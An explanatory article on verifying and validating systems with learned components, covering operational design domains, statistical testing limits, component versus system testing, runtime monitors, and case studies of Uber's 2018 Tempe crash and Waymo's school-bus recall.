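# Verifying and validating systems with learned components: operating domains, test coverage and the limits of statistical testing

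## What are learned components, and what does it mean to verify and validate them?

Before letting people depend on a system, engineers verify that it meets its stated requirements and validate that a system meeting all of them would be safe and useful where people will actually use it. Engineers developed verification and validation for machines and programs designed piece by piece. They now have to apply them to systems with learned components, which are parts that get their behaviour from data instead of from rules a programmer wrote.

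The standard example is a neural network that finds pedestrians in camera images. Nobody specifies what a pedestrian looks like. Instead, according to *Traceability of Deep Neural Networks* (Aravantinos and Diehl, 2018), engineers supply images with the pedestrians marked, an architecture (the sequence of arithmetic operations the network carries out) and a loss function (a formula for how wrong an answer is). A training program then reduces the loss by adjusting the network's weights, the stored numbers used in that arithmetic, without changing the code.

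Aviation has begun with modest uses, such as a small neural network from Collins Aerospace that recommends a cruising altitude to the pilot, which Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer describe in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*. The US aviation regulator, the FAA, separates "learned" AI, which stays fixed in service, from "learning" AI, which keeps adapting, in its 2024 *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance*. Engineers can assess a fixed component before release and assess each new version again. A component that changes in use has no finished version to assess, and the FAA still regards how to assure such components as a research topic.

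### The parts of a driverless car

*Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) uses a four-stage model of autonomous systems: sense, understand, decide and act. In a driverless car, these stages consist of five parts.

The sensors collect raw data. The car that Uber was testing in Arizona in 2018 carried one lidar (a device that measures distance with laser pulses), eight radars and eleven cameras, according to the NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents. A perception model turns the data into a list of objects, each with a position, a speed and a class such as "vehicle" or "pedestrian". A prediction model estimates where each object will go next. The planner computes a path and speed that avoid the objects' predicted paths, and the controller converts the plan into steering, throttle and brake commands.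 Perception almost always relies on learned components, while prediction and planning may be learned, hand-written or a mixture.

Newer designs divide the system differently. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a robotaxi design in which one learned encoder fuses camera, lidar and radar data, while a second model, trained on images and text, interprets rare scenes such as a burning vehicle ahead. A decoder uses both outputs to predict what other road users will do and to generate the car's own trajectory. A separate onboard layer then checks each trajectory against physical limits and traffic law. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) says this layer is also partly AI, so it needs verification and validation too.

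Tesla has gone further, relying on cameras alone and on an end-to-end system, according to Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026). In a pure end-to-end design, one network turns images into driving commands. Waymo, which competes with Tesla, objects that engineers can hardly tell how such a network arrives at a command. A system with fewer intermediate outputs also gives testers fewer places to check it. The five parts are best read as five jobs that any driverless car must do, whether or not a separate component does each one.

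### Passing verification and failing validation

The computer scientist Barry Boehm distinguished verification from validation with two questions. Baylor University's *The Difference Between Verification and Validation in Software Testing* gives them as "Am I building the product right?" for verification and "Am I building the right product?" for validation. NASA engineers run verification tests against an approved list of requirements, in controlled surroundings where they can analyse a failure. They run validation tests under realistic or simulated conditions to find out how the product performs when typical users use it.

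Uber's test car shows how a component can satisfy the first question and fail the second. On the night of 18 March 2018, it struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, away from any crosswalk. The car's path predictor was designed to give each object a goal based on the object's class. A vehicle in a traffic lane, for instance, would normally get the goal of continuing along that lane, but pedestrians who were not near a crosswalk got no explicit goal. The software could still project a crossing from a pedestrian's observed movement, but only while perception kept classifying the person as a pedestrian. Whenever an object's class changed, the predictor discarded its earlier positions. It treated objects of class "other" as stationary.

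These rules explain the NTSB's timeline. Radar detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact, and the system classified her as a vehicle. Over the next four seconds the class switched repeatedly between "vehicle" and "other" and then to "bicycle", but never to "pedestrian". The system therefore predicted that she would either stay still or travel along the neighbouring lane. It did not predict that she would be fully in the car's way until 1.2 seconds before impact. That prediction triggered a one-second delay before emergency braking, which Uber had introduced because it feared false alarms. The car was travelling at 39 mph when it hit her.

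During the trip the system reported no sensor or system failure. The predictor did what its specification laid down, so it would have passed a test against that specification. The specification itself was at fault, because the system's design "did not include a consideration for jaywalking pedestrians", as the NTSB put it (quoted in Fortune, 2019). A realistic trial with someone wheeling a bicycle across the road mid-block could have exposed the gap. Uber later changed the software to keep an object's history when its class changes. The predictor was not the only cause, since the safety operator had been looking down at a phone, and the NTSB also faulted the company's oversight of its operators.

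Mature products can have the same kind of gap. In December 2025 Waymo recalled the software of 3,067 cars because some had stopped for school buses and then driven past them while the stop arms were still out, though no collision resulted. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), the cars had a feature to avoid obstructing buses and other priority vehicles. An update then changed how the software predicted what other road users would do, after which a car waiting for a school bus would sometimes compute that it was in the bus's way and drive on.

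### Tracing requirements to code

Makers of safety-critical software traditionally link every requirement to the code that meets it and to the tests that check it. DO-178C, the main standard for airborne software, requires these links. Following them in both directions helps engineers find code that meets no requirement and may do something unwanted, as well as requirements that have no code because somebody probably forgot them. Most requirements are too broad to link directly to code, so engineers first break them down into low-level requirements, which are precise enough for a programmer to implement without further information. In an example from Aravantinos and Diehl, a programmer writes a function to meet requirement REQ_123 and puts that number in a comment above the function.

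"Detect pedestrians" is hard to break down into low-level requirements. If engineers could do so, Aravantinos and Diehl argue, they could program the pieces by hand and would not need a network. In a learned component, the training images, architecture and training settings replace the low-level requirements, and the weights replace most of the code. Part of the requirement is therefore a set of examples. If hardly any of them show people pushing bicycles, the omission may not be deliberate, and there may be no document in which a reviewer could find it.

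Reading the finished network does not help much with verification. The FAA gives the example of a large network with thousands of weights, each used in basic arithmetic that nobody can trace to a higher-level requirement. Engineers can still trace a requirement to training data and test cases, according to *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021), but they typically cannot identify which parts of the network meet it. In this way they can show that the network handles particular examples correctly, but not that it does so in general.

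Some of the usual testing criteria also work poorly for neural networks. Programmers measure structural coverage, the share of the code that their tests have run, because an untested branch in a hand-written program may hide a bug. But a typical network carries out the same operations on every input, so a single test case can yield 100% coverage, as Bezzecchi and colleagues point out. Full coverage therefore doesn't show that the testing was thorough. Engineers also can't require a network to pass every test, because people use networks for problems that have no perfect solution. A detector that misses 2 pedestrians in 100 may be the best its makers can build.

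A network may also be so sensitive that a little noise or a change of light alters its output, and no line of code shows where this will happen. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that the FAA expects applicants to set requirements for this sensitivity and to show that the deployed system meets them. The Uber log shows the kind of unstable output that later parts of a system may have to handle, whatever caused it in that case. Within about a second, the woman's classification alternated several times between "vehicle" and "other" while she kept walking.

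A fixed neural network generally gives the same output whenever it receives the same input. Bezzecchi and colleagues stress that the outputs are neither random nor unpredictable, and the FAA describes learned AI as fixed and deterministic. Some writers on certification nevertheless attribute the difficulty to randomness, and *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (2026) treats neural networks as breaking the assumption that the same input always gives the same output. The paper also quotes a more accurate description from an earlier aviation study, which calls the link between requirements and implementation "statistical rather than deterministic". Engineers can only estimate, from samples, what share of the network's outputs is correct. ED-324, a standard built around this fact, is still a draft. *WG-114*, the working group responsible for it at the European aviation standards body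 EUROCAE, has a target publication date of 31 December 2026.

### Hazard, risk and confidence

Safety engineers give several everyday words strict meanings. A hazard is a state of the system that can lead to harm in unfavourable circumstances. A car that is not slowing for a person in its lane is in a hazardous state, even if the person jumps clear. A failure rate is the number of failures per unit of use, such as per hour or per mile. Risk combines how often harm occurs with how severe it is, and residual risk is the risk that remains once all safety measures are in place.

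An example with invented figures shows how these fit together. A car's perception system loses track of a pedestrian for a dangerously long time once in 1,000 hours, and in one out of 100 such cases the pedestrian is in the car's path and cannot get away. The car would then hit somebody once in 100,000 hours. An emergency brake that prevents nine out of ten of these collisions reduces the frequency to once in a million hours. The residual risk is the combination of that frequency and the severity of the injuries. This calculation assumes that the brake still prevents nine out of ten collisions when perception has failed, which is optimistic if the same heavy rain impairs both.

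Engineers cannot observe such a rate directly, so they count the failures in a limited number of test hours and calculate an upper limit on the rate. Suppose they report with 95% confidence that a car fails less than once in 10,000 hours. This means that if many teams ran such trials and did the same calculation, at least 95% of them would get a limit above the true rate. It does not mean that 95% of journeys are safe. Strictly, it does not even mean there is a 95% probability that this car's rate is below the limit, because that probability depends on an assumption about the rate before the trial. The limit is also valid only if the test hours resemble the hours of real use. Even a trial with no failures gives a limit above zero, and only more testing can lower it.

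### From camera frames to hours of driving

Developers usually score a perception model by the image, while the public cares about hours and miles. The conversion is simple. At 10 frames a second a camera delivers 36,000 frames an hour, so if *p* is the share of frames with an error,

errors per hour = 36,000 × *p*.

At 10 frames per second, a model that gets one frame in 1,000 wrong makes 36 errors an hour. If it gets one in a million wrong, it makes an error about every 28 hours. To average one error in a million hours, it could get no more than one frame in 36 billion wrong.

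These numbers don't measure how often a car will crash. Suppose each of the 36 errors in an hour is a failure to detect a pedestrian. If the errors are scattered, each gap lasts a tenth of a second, in which a car at 45 mph travels two metres. Software can fill such a gap using the pedestrian's last detected position. If all 36 errors come in a row, the car travels 72 metres without detecting the pedestrian, though the hourly average is the same. Long runs of errors are a real concern because neighbouring frames show nearly the same scene, so a model that fails on one is likely to fail on the next. The danger also depends on whether the missed pedestrian is on the pavement or in the lane, and whether another sensor has detected them.

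A crash can also happen without a missed detection, because which errors matter depends on how the rest of the car responds to them. Uber's system tracked the woman in Tempe from 5.6 seconds before impact until the car struck her, but it misclassified her the whole time. A test that counted only missed detections would have found no error.

Engineers have three main tools for getting from scores like these to a justified claim about the whole car. First, they specify the operational design domain (ODD), which *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data* (Christensen, Köster and colleagues, 2026) defines as the conditions in which a system is meant to work safely, such as certain roads, speeds and weather. Second, they test every important part of that domain. Third, they use statistical argument to work out how often the system could still fail, based on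 the test results and experience in service.

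## Why can a system be unsafe when each of its models has passed its tests?

Engineers usually test a single model by running it on a fixed set of recorded inputs and reporting how often its outputs match answers that people have marked. In a self-driving car, some of the model's errors have no effect on what the car does, while others are dangerous. The model also runs for hours, the car's movements determine what its sensors pick up next, and other software acts on each output. Any of these differences from the test can make a system unsafe even though its models score well.

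### Some errors matter much more than others

The usual score for an object detector is mean average precision (mAP). It combines the share of real objects that the detector finds with the share of its detections that are real, averaged over classes such as cars and pedestrians. Missing a parked car 50 metres away in the next lane lowers this score as much as missing a car 10 metres ahead on a collision course (Kaul, Bultmann and colleagues, 2026, *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving*).

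They propose scoring each error by the braking or steering it would demand. If an object ahead moves at a steady speed, the car must brake at a rate of at least

*a* = *v*² / (2(*R* − *vt*))

to avoid hitting it, where *v* is the speed at which the car is closing in, *R* the distance and *t* the car's reaction time. Take a closing speed of 15 metres per second and a reaction time of 0.3 seconds. An object 50 metres away then requires braking at 2.5 m/s², which is moderate. At 20 metres the figure is 7.3 m/s², which is close to an emergency stop.

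For a missed object, Kaul and colleagues record the highest braking demand during the miss. For a phantom, a detected object that does not exist, they multiply the average braking demand by the phantom's duration to get the speed the car would lose for no reason. They leave out objects that could not plausibly collide with the car within five seconds. On two public collections of recorded driving, nuScenes and Argoverse 2, between 65% and 93% of the errors fell below their thresholds for a critical error. The percentages depend on the thresholds, but a score that counts all errors equally appears to consist largely of errors that would hardly have affected the drive.

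The direction of an error matters as well. Suppose one detector places its box around a truck ahead a metre too close, and another places it a metre too far away. Standard measures can give both boxes the same score, but only the second would lead the car to brake too late. *Rethink 3D Object Detection from Physical World* (2025) therefore proposes a score that rejects a detection if it places the object's nearest surface more than a set margin too far away.

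*Safety-Aligned 3D Object Detection* (Liao, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports how well such scores track collisions in a simulator where the car acted on the detector's output. Ignoring the sign, mAP had a correlation of 0.699 with the collision rate, where 1 would be a perfect straight-line relationship. The correlation was 0.925 for a combined score that also rewards boxes that cover the side of the object facing the car and do not place it too far away. The researchers designed the combined score themselves, so a comparison by another group would carry more weight.

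They also changed how they trained SparseDrive, a published model that handles both perception and planning, so that errors on the near side of an object counted for more. The share of planned paths that led to a collision fell from 0.111% to 0.078%, averaged over ten training runs. The standard detection score also fell, from 52.4% to 51.5%, so a developer who used that score to choose between the two versions would have kept the one with more collisions.

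More accurate detection can lead to worse decisions. In *The Decision Value of Perception Compute*, Cong and Luong (2026) ran the same detectors on low-resolution and high-resolution images, passed the results to several braking and path-planning programs, and scored the resulting decisions. In one scene, the high-resolution version found a bus that the low-resolution version had missed, but the software wrongly placed the bus in the car's path and braked hard unnecessarily. In each setting they tested at scale, and in nearly all the smaller ones, higher resolution made the decision worse in 34% to 62% of the cases where it made any difference. Across all 850 nuScenes scenes, using high resolution throughout reduced their measure of bad braking by 1%, with an uncertainty range from an 18% increase to a 17% reduction. Other detectors and planners could give quite different figures.

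### Errors last

Suppose a detector misses a visible pedestrian in 1% of frames, and the software that uses its output can bridge a gap of up to nine frames. Ten misses in a row, which last one second at 10 frames a second, are dangerous.

If every miss were independent of the one before, like the throw of a die, the chance of missing a pedestrian in ten given frames would be

0.01¹⁰ = 10⁻²⁰.

If a detector misses pedestrians in 1% of frames and the misses are independent, a fleet that met 100,000 pedestrians a day, each for ten frames, would miss someone in all ten frames about once in almost three trillion years. But the misses may instead depend entirely on the pedestrian. The detector might miss one pedestrian in 100 in all ten frames, perhaps because of a dark coat or a bicycle alongside, and never miss anyone else. It would still miss 1% of frames, but the same fleet would fail to see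 1,000 people a day.

Most real detectors probably fall in between. If the overall miss rate is still 1% but each miss has a 90% chance of being followed by another, the chance of ten misses in a row is 0.01 × 0.9⁹, which is about 0.4%, or roughly one encounter in 260.

Testers cannot distinguish between these detectors using a test set of unrelated images, because it contains no neighbouring frames. They can use video instead, if they keep track of each pedestrian rather than pooling all the frames. An hour of video contains 36,000 frames but perhaps only 50 pedestrians, and if the misses depend on the person, the effective sample size is closer to 50.

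Kaul and colleagues found errors that lasted many seconds in the output of published detection and tracking software. In one recording, a detector missed a real car almost directly ahead for about 16 seconds. The braking demand peaked at 2.4 m/s², then fell to zero as both vehicles slowed to a stop. In another, the software reported an object that wasn't there, 20 to 25 metres ahead, for 19 seconds. No single frame required braking harder than 1.6 m/s², but over the whole period the car would have slowed by 26 km/h. The researchers chose both cases as illustrations, so the cases do not show how common such errors are.

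### The system's actions change its later inputs

In a test on recorded data, the model's output doesn't affect the next image, but on the road, if the model steers the car slightly to the left, the camera takes the next image from further to the left.

Suppose a network that keeps a car in its lane was trained and tested on recordings of careful drivers who stayed near the middle. It makes a steering error in one step out of 1,000. After an error, the car is off-centre and its camera records views that were rare in training. In the worst case, the network then gets every later step wrong.

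On recorded data, the makers would expect 0.1 wrong steps in every 100. When the network is steering, the chance that it has gone wrong by step *n* is 1 − 0.999ⁿ. If it never recovers, adding up these chances for the first 100 steps gives 4.9 expected wrong steps, about 50 times as many. Over 1,000 steps, the expected totals are 1 on recorded data and 368 with the network steering, so the gap grows with the length of the drive. A real network would often recover, and engineers can add off-centre views to the training data, but they cannot tell from the score on recorded data whether they have added enough.

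Feedback can also help the car recover from an error. A car that misses a pedestrian at 60 metres may detect the same person at 40 metres and still have time to stop. A test without feedback can therefore underestimate the car's safety as well as overestimate it.

Cong and Luong checked how well scores for single decisions predicted what happened next. They started a driving simulator from recorded situations, fed the planner replayed detections and let it drive for eight seconds. In 70 cases the choice of detector changed the safety of the outcome. The single-decision score agreed with the eight-second result on the direction of that change in 57% of these cases, with an uncertainty range of 40% to 73%, so it might be no better than chance at predicting the next eight seconds. Even a measure that includes the planner therefore cannot replace closed-loop testing, in which the system's actions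 affect what it senses next.

### The school-bus recall

Components can also interact in ways that tests of individual components don't cover. Waymo's school-bus recall of December 2025 is a well-documented example because the company had to explain the fault to NHTSA, the US vehicle safety regulator.

Waymo's software had long included features to stop its cars from holding up buses and other priority vehicles. A release dated 20 August 2025, which reached most of the fleet in mid-September, changed how the software predicted what other road users intended. With the new predictions, a car waiting for a school bus sometimes calculated that it was blocking the bus or another priority vehicle. The older features then made it drive on while the bus still had its red lights flashing or its stop arm out.

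A test of the prediction model would compare its forecasts with what other road users did next. A test of the older features would check that a car actually blocking a bus moves out of the way. Neither test needs to include a car that is correctly waiting at a stop arm while the older features use the new forecasts. The new prediction method may well have been more accurate than the old one, but outsiders cannot tell because Waymo's filing included no test results for it.

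The first known case occurred on 22 September, when a car slowed to 5 mph for a school bus and then went past it. Waymo found it by monitoring its fleet. In October its engineers traced a rise in such events to its cause. On 30 October a company safety committee decided to send out a correction before the next regular release, and all affected cars received it between 5 and 17 November. The new software no longer prioritizes making way for another vehicle over staying stopped for a school bus. Waymo linked the fault to 12 traffic citations from 25 September to 14 November and to no collisions. On 2 December, after the repair was complete, it decided to issue a formal recall.

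Outsiders noticed the problem too. NHTSA opened its investigation because of a media report about a car in Atlanta (NHTSA, *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus*). The school district in Austin, Texas, counted 19 illegal passes (Michigan Public, *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses*). In one, the student who had just crossed in front of the car was still in the road.

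According to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing*, the Austin district reported five more incidents in November, after Waymo said it had updated the software. The company believed, however, that its cars now handled school buses better than human drivers do.

Another case, on 12 January 2026, involved a different interaction, between a car's software and a remote human assistant. According to the preliminary account in NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), an empty Waymo car in Austin was the first vehicle to stop for a bus that was picking up students. Its software then sent an assistant in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. The car had stopped correctly, and a test of its driving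 software alone would not have included the assistant's wrong answer.

In November 2026 NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the correction had been adequate. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that the inquiry covers 2,895 vehicles and that most of the incidents under review happened after the correction was in place. Waymo replies that it has received no school-bus citation since March (St-Pierre, 2026, *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions*). That is encouraging but limited evidence, since a car can pass a bus without anyone issuing a citation, as happened in the first case in Waymo's chronology.

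### The crash in Tempe

Uber's fatal crash in 2018 shows that design choices can combine badly even when each has some reason behind it. NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) lists how the software classified the woman with the bicycle, and the path it predicted for her, as the car approached.

| Seconds before impact | Class | Predicted path |
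|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switching between vehicle and other | Switching between stationary and along the left lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's path |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane, fully in its path |

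Each time the software changed her class, it discarded her earlier positions, so it usually predicted movement only after her class had stayed the same for a moment, and then along the road instead of across it. At 1.5 seconds the planner treated her as stationary and computed a path around her to the right. She was walking in that direction, and 0.3 seconds later the path was no longer possible.

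The braking rules then made things worse. Uber had limited automatic braking to 7 m/s², about three-quarters of what police calculated the car could achieve on that road. Avoiding the woman would have required harder braking, so the software began its one-second pause, in which the operator could take over. It did not alert the operator, and the car travelled about another 19 metres. After the pause, the design allowed hard braking only if it could still prevent the collision, and it no longer could. With 0.2 seconds left before impact, the software sounded an alarm and started to slow the car gently.

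The braking software might have passed a test in which it received a correct prediction four seconds ahead. The rules relied on early warnings from the predictor and, failing that, on an alert operator. But the changing classes delayed the warning, and the operator looked down for about five of the last six seconds. The NTSB named her distraction as the probable cause and Uber's inadequate risk assessment as a contributing factor. A few months earlier, the company had reduced the crew in each car from two people to one.

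Uber's fleet had driven this route about 50,000 times without revealing the danger, even though operators told investigators that they routinely encountered jaywalkers while the cars were driving themselves. Uber later made the software keep an object's history, removed the pause, and made the software allow for pedestrians crossing away from crosswalks. In the company's simulation of the crash, the revised software recognised the woman as a pedestrian at 88 metres and began braking more than four seconds before the original moment of impact.

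### Safe systems with imperfect models

The same dependence on the rest of the system means that a model need not be perfect. In one of Cong and Luong's experiments with a braking program, switching from low to high resolution changed the braking score in only 273 of 3,376 frames, or 8%. In the other frames, any differences between the two sets of detections did not affect the score.

How many errors a system can tolerate depends on its other parts. When Cong and Luong gave two published planners the same 1,440 situations, the change in resolution affected one planner's safety score in 45 of them and the other's in only 5. A planner that ignored the detector altogether would be affected in none of them, so a low count is not good in itself. Engineers want a planner that responds to real hazards and copes with errors, for example by remembering where an object was, slowing down when the picture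 is unclear or keeping a larger distance.

A separate safety system can also help. The car in Tempe was a Volvo with its own automatic emergency brake, which Uber's system switched off whenever it took control because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and the brakes could not prioritize conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's movements, assuming that its sensors worked perfectly. Its emergency brake avoided the collision in 17 and reduced the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. With that brake active, she might have lived even if Uber's perception system had made the same mistakes. A backup gives less protection, however, if the same conditions disable both systems.

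These examples suggest that a model's requirements should limit how long it may miss an object that the car could hit. If the tracking software can safely bridge a half-second gap in detections, a detector with brief, scattered misses in 1% of frames may be good enough, while one that misses only 0.1% of frames, but for two seconds at a time, may not be. Engineers can set this limit only once they know how the rest of the system behaves, and they have to review it whenever another component changes.

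### What component tests are good for

Component tests remain useful, mainly because they are cheap and easy to repeat. Developers can run a new version of a detector on a million stored images before installing it in a car, and see at once whether it has become worse at finding cyclists at night. A failure in a full-system test may have many causes, and tests of individual parts help narrow them down.

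Component tests can also rule out a model. Liao and colleagues note that a planner cannot reliably avoid obstacles that the detector misses or misplaces unless it drives very cautiously. A detector that often misses nearby pedestrians is therefore not ready for the road. Kaul and colleagues similarly recommend using their own measures to screen detectors and pick out serious failures for closer study, but not to replace closed-loop safety validation.

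Engineers can also use a component test to check that one part handles another's errors. To test Waymo's school-bus correction, they could give the planner a bus with its stop arm out and many different predictions, including wrong ones, and check that the car always stays where it is. To cover what happened in January 2026, they would also have to include wrong answers from the remote assistant.

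## How is the operating domain specified, and how does a system notice that it has left it?

A requirement such as "never lose a pedestrian for more than half a second" means little until engineers state in what weather, on which roads and at what speeds it has to hold. They state these conditions in the operational design domain (ODD), a term from J3016, the automated driving vocabulary published by the engineering society SAE International. J3016 defines the ODD as the conditions under which a driving automation system is specifically designed to function, including the time of day and any traffic or road features that must be present or absent. EASA, the European aviation regulator, applies almost the same definition to learned components in aircraft, as Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026) note in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*.

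"Designed to function" describes what the makers intend, so a system may still fail inside its ODD or work well outside it. A system can also leave its ODD in the middle of a trip, for example if it starts to rain and the ODD covers only dry weather.

### What an ODD lists

The British standard PAS 1883 (BSI, 2020) and the international standard ISO 34503 (2023) give engineers a common checklist. Both arrange the conditions as a tree with three main branches. Scenery covers what stays in place during a trip, such as road type, junctions, tunnels, roadworks and whether the road surface is dry, icy or flooded. Environmental conditions include weather, smoke and dust, light, and radio or satellite connections. Dynamic elements are the other traffic and the car's own speed. Each branch divides until it reaches something an engineer can measure. For example, the environmental branch divides into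 weather, then rainfall, which is measured in millimetres per hour.

The standards leave the values to the maker. A small ODD for an imaginary robotaxi, with invented values, might look like this.

| Attribute | Permitted | Excluded | How the car can check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Area and roads | Mapped city streets with limits up to 45 mph | Freeways, unpaved roads, railway crossings | Satellite position and map |
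| Roadworks | Single lanes closed with cones | Workers directing traffic by hand | Cameras, lidar, notices from the city |
| Road surface | Dry or wet | Ice, snow, water deeper than 5 cm | Cameras, lidar, thermometer, flood alerts |
| Rain | Up to 7 mm per hour | Heavier rain, hail, snowfall | Rain sensor, weather service |
| Visibility | At least 200 m | Thicker fog or smoke | Lidar range, cameras |
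| Light | Daylight, or night on lit streets | Night on unlit streets | Clock, map, light sensor |
| Own speed | Up to 45 mph, or 35 mph in rain | Anything faster | Wheel sensors |
| Other road users | Vehicles, cyclists, and pedestrians anywhere on the road | Parades and crowds filling the road | Cameras, lidar, event calendar |

The speed limit in this table depends on the rain. Christensen and colleagues call the list of attributes and ranges the taxonomy of an ODD, and the dependencies between them its ontology. Experts can often write down the ranges easily, but the dependencies are much harder to foresee, especially those involving weather.

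The maker also has to decide how the ODD treats conditions missing from the table, such as a fallen power line. If the ODD permits everything it does not explicitly exclude, the robotaxi may drive on. A more cautious rule is to permit only the listed conditions, which puts a street with a power line across it outside the domain. That rule works only if the car can tell that something is wrong with the street.

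The last column is often the weakest part of an ODD. A map can show whether a road is a freeway, but the depth of standing water is much harder to establish because a camera mostly captures the surface.

### From roads and weather to pixels

The table describes the world around the car, but a pedestrian detector receives only pixels. Rain of 5 mm per hour may hardly affect an image taken at noon through a clean lens, but at night, with headlights reflecting off the wet road, the same rain may hide a pedestrian. Mud on the lens can blur the image even on a dry day when the car satisfies every row of the table. A model can therefore receive inputs unlike any in its training data while the car is well inside its ODD.

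Geometry is the easiest part to translate. An object of height *H* at distance *Z* has a height in the image of

*h* = *fH* / *Z*,

where *f* is the camera's focal length in pixels. Suppose the robotaxi drives at 45 mph, takes half a second to react and brakes at 4 m/s². It then needs about 60 metres to stop. With a focal length of 1,000 pixels, a child 1.2 metres tall at that distance is 20 pixels high in the image, so the detector has to find children of that size. Lowering the top speed to 35 mph shortens the stopping distance to 38 metres, and the smallest child the detector has to find grows to 31 pixels.

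Aviation researchers have done this translation for a system that finds the runway in a camera image to work out the aircraft's position. Dario and colleagues take their ODD from a 2024 paper by Cappi and colleagues. The runway must have distinctive markings and be fully visible, and the aircraft must be flying in clear daylight, without fog or rain, inside the landing cone of exactly one runway. The cone extends from 0.08 to 3 nautical miles from the runway, with a descent path of 2.2 to 3.8 degrees, up to 4 degrees of deviation to either side, and limits on how far the aircraft may tilt or turn.

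Cappi and colleagues project these ranges into the image to find the positions and sizes at which a runway can appear. For a 45-metre-wide runway and a camera with a focal length of 2,000 pixels, the formula above gives a width of about 16 pixels at the far end of the cone and about 600 at the near end. The researchers also define the visual features that people use to recognise a runway. Engineers can use the positions, sizes and features to check whether a set of images matches the ODD.

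Dario and colleagues compared the 12,212 training images of LARD, a public collection of synthetic runway images, with the cone and found that only 64% were inside it. They removed the rest before training. They could not check the weather condition this way because the images have no weather records. Engineers also have no formula as simple as the one for size to convert millimetres of rain into contrast or blur, so they have to collect or simulate images in the rain and measure the effect.

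### Deriving the domain from data

Experts normally write the ODD early in development. Christensen and colleagues propose deriving it afterwards from recorded conditions that are known to belong to it. Each record is a point whose coordinates are measurements such as speed and altitude. The method surrounds each point with a bell-shaped function that equals 1 at the point itself and falls towards 0 with distance. For a new condition *x*, it combines the values *a*₁, *a*₂, …, *a*ₙ of these functions into a single score:

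α(*x*) = 1 − (1 − *a*₁)(1 − *a*₂) … (1 − *a*ₙ).

If two nearby records each contribute 0.6 and the others contribute nothing, the score is 1 − 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.84. The condition counts as inside the ODD if its score reaches a threshold. To choose the threshold, engineers hold back some records and decide what share of genuine ones the method may wrongly exclude. The functions are wide where records lie close together, which closes the gaps between them, and narrow around isolated records. Engineers can also supply points known to be outside the ODD, and the program shrinks the functions that contribute most to the score at each of those points until it is low enough.

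The researchers tested the method on a system that warns pilots of collisions with other aircraft, whose ODD they already knew. They used 622,110 recorded states for the vertical part of the system and 385,925 for the horizontal part, and then checked a million test points. Over 99% of the points that the method placed inside the ODD belonged there, compared with 79% of all test points for the vertical part and 74% for the horizontal part.

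However, with the threshold set to exclude 10% of genuine records, the method recognised only 59% of the test points in the vertical ODD and 46% of those in the horizontal one. The 10% applies to new records from the same source, whereas the test points also covered large parts of the ODD that no recorded flight had visited.

A simpler approach is to wrap the tightest convex surface around all the records, but this also encloses any holes in the data. In a test where the researchers had deliberately excluded a region, the convex surface wrongly included 55% of the points from that region. The new method included 4%, or 0.6% after the researchers gave it points from the region as examples of what to exclude.

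An ODD that is too narrow restricts service but is fairly safe. A more serious limitation is that the records show where a system has operated, whether or not it was safe there. If a robotaxi fleet had often driven through shallow floods without incident, the method would include shallow floods in the ODD. Christensen and colleagues therefore offer the method as a supplement to expert judgment and leave safety within the domain to other work.

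### Monitoring the system while it runs

Once the ODD is specified, the system has to check that it is still operating within it. The runway experiment by Dario and colleagues used three monitors in sequence, each of which could reject an image.

Before the network processes the image, the ODD monitor takes the aircraft's position and attitude from other instruments and compares them with the limits of the cone. The monitor is ordinary rule-based software, which engineers can verify by established methods. But it can check only what an instrument measures. Although fog was outside the ODD, the monitor would still have accepted a foggy image taken from a permitted position.

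An out-of-distribution monitor then compared the image with the training data. It calculated the image's brightness, colour saturation, amount of edges and entropy (how varied the pixel values are), and rejected the image if any of the four was more extreme than nearly all the values in training. Such a monitor may catch fog or a faulty camera, but it would probably miss a truck on the runway, which hardly changes any of the four numbers. Detecting unfamiliar content requires a more complex method, usually another learned component that engineers also have to assess.

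The last monitor checks for signs that the network's output is unreliable. The researchers recorded the numbers in the network's last layer each time it correctly detected a runway in the training data, and grouped them into boxes, which are sets of permitted ranges. In use, the monitor rejected any detection whose numbers fell outside every box. Other methods estimate uncertainty more directly, for example by running several separately trained networks and treating disagreement as a warning. Using the network's own confidence score takes the least computation, but neural networks often give high confidence scores to wrong answers.

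The system then has to respond to the alarm. An aircraft can discard the image and rely on other instruments, or alert the pilot. A driverless car has to slow down, pull over, stop or call a remote assistant, and none of these is safe everywhere.

Dario and colleagues tested the monitors on 2,212 synthetic images of 79 runways that were not in the network's training data. They used a small detector and a strict standard for how closely its box had to match the runway. The first three columns of figures below give percentages of all images. The last column, calculated from the others, gives the error rate among images the monitors accepted.

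| Monitor | Wrong outputs caught | Wrong outputs missed | Correct outputs rejected | Errors among accepted images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 20.2% | 0% | 20.2% |
| ODD | 4.6% | 15.6% | 15.9% | 19.6% |
| Unusual images | 4.1% | 16.1% | 15.0% | 19.9% |
| Network's internal values | 4.0% | 16.2% | 6.6% | 18.1% |
| All three | 9.7% | 10.5% | 31.1% | 17.7% |

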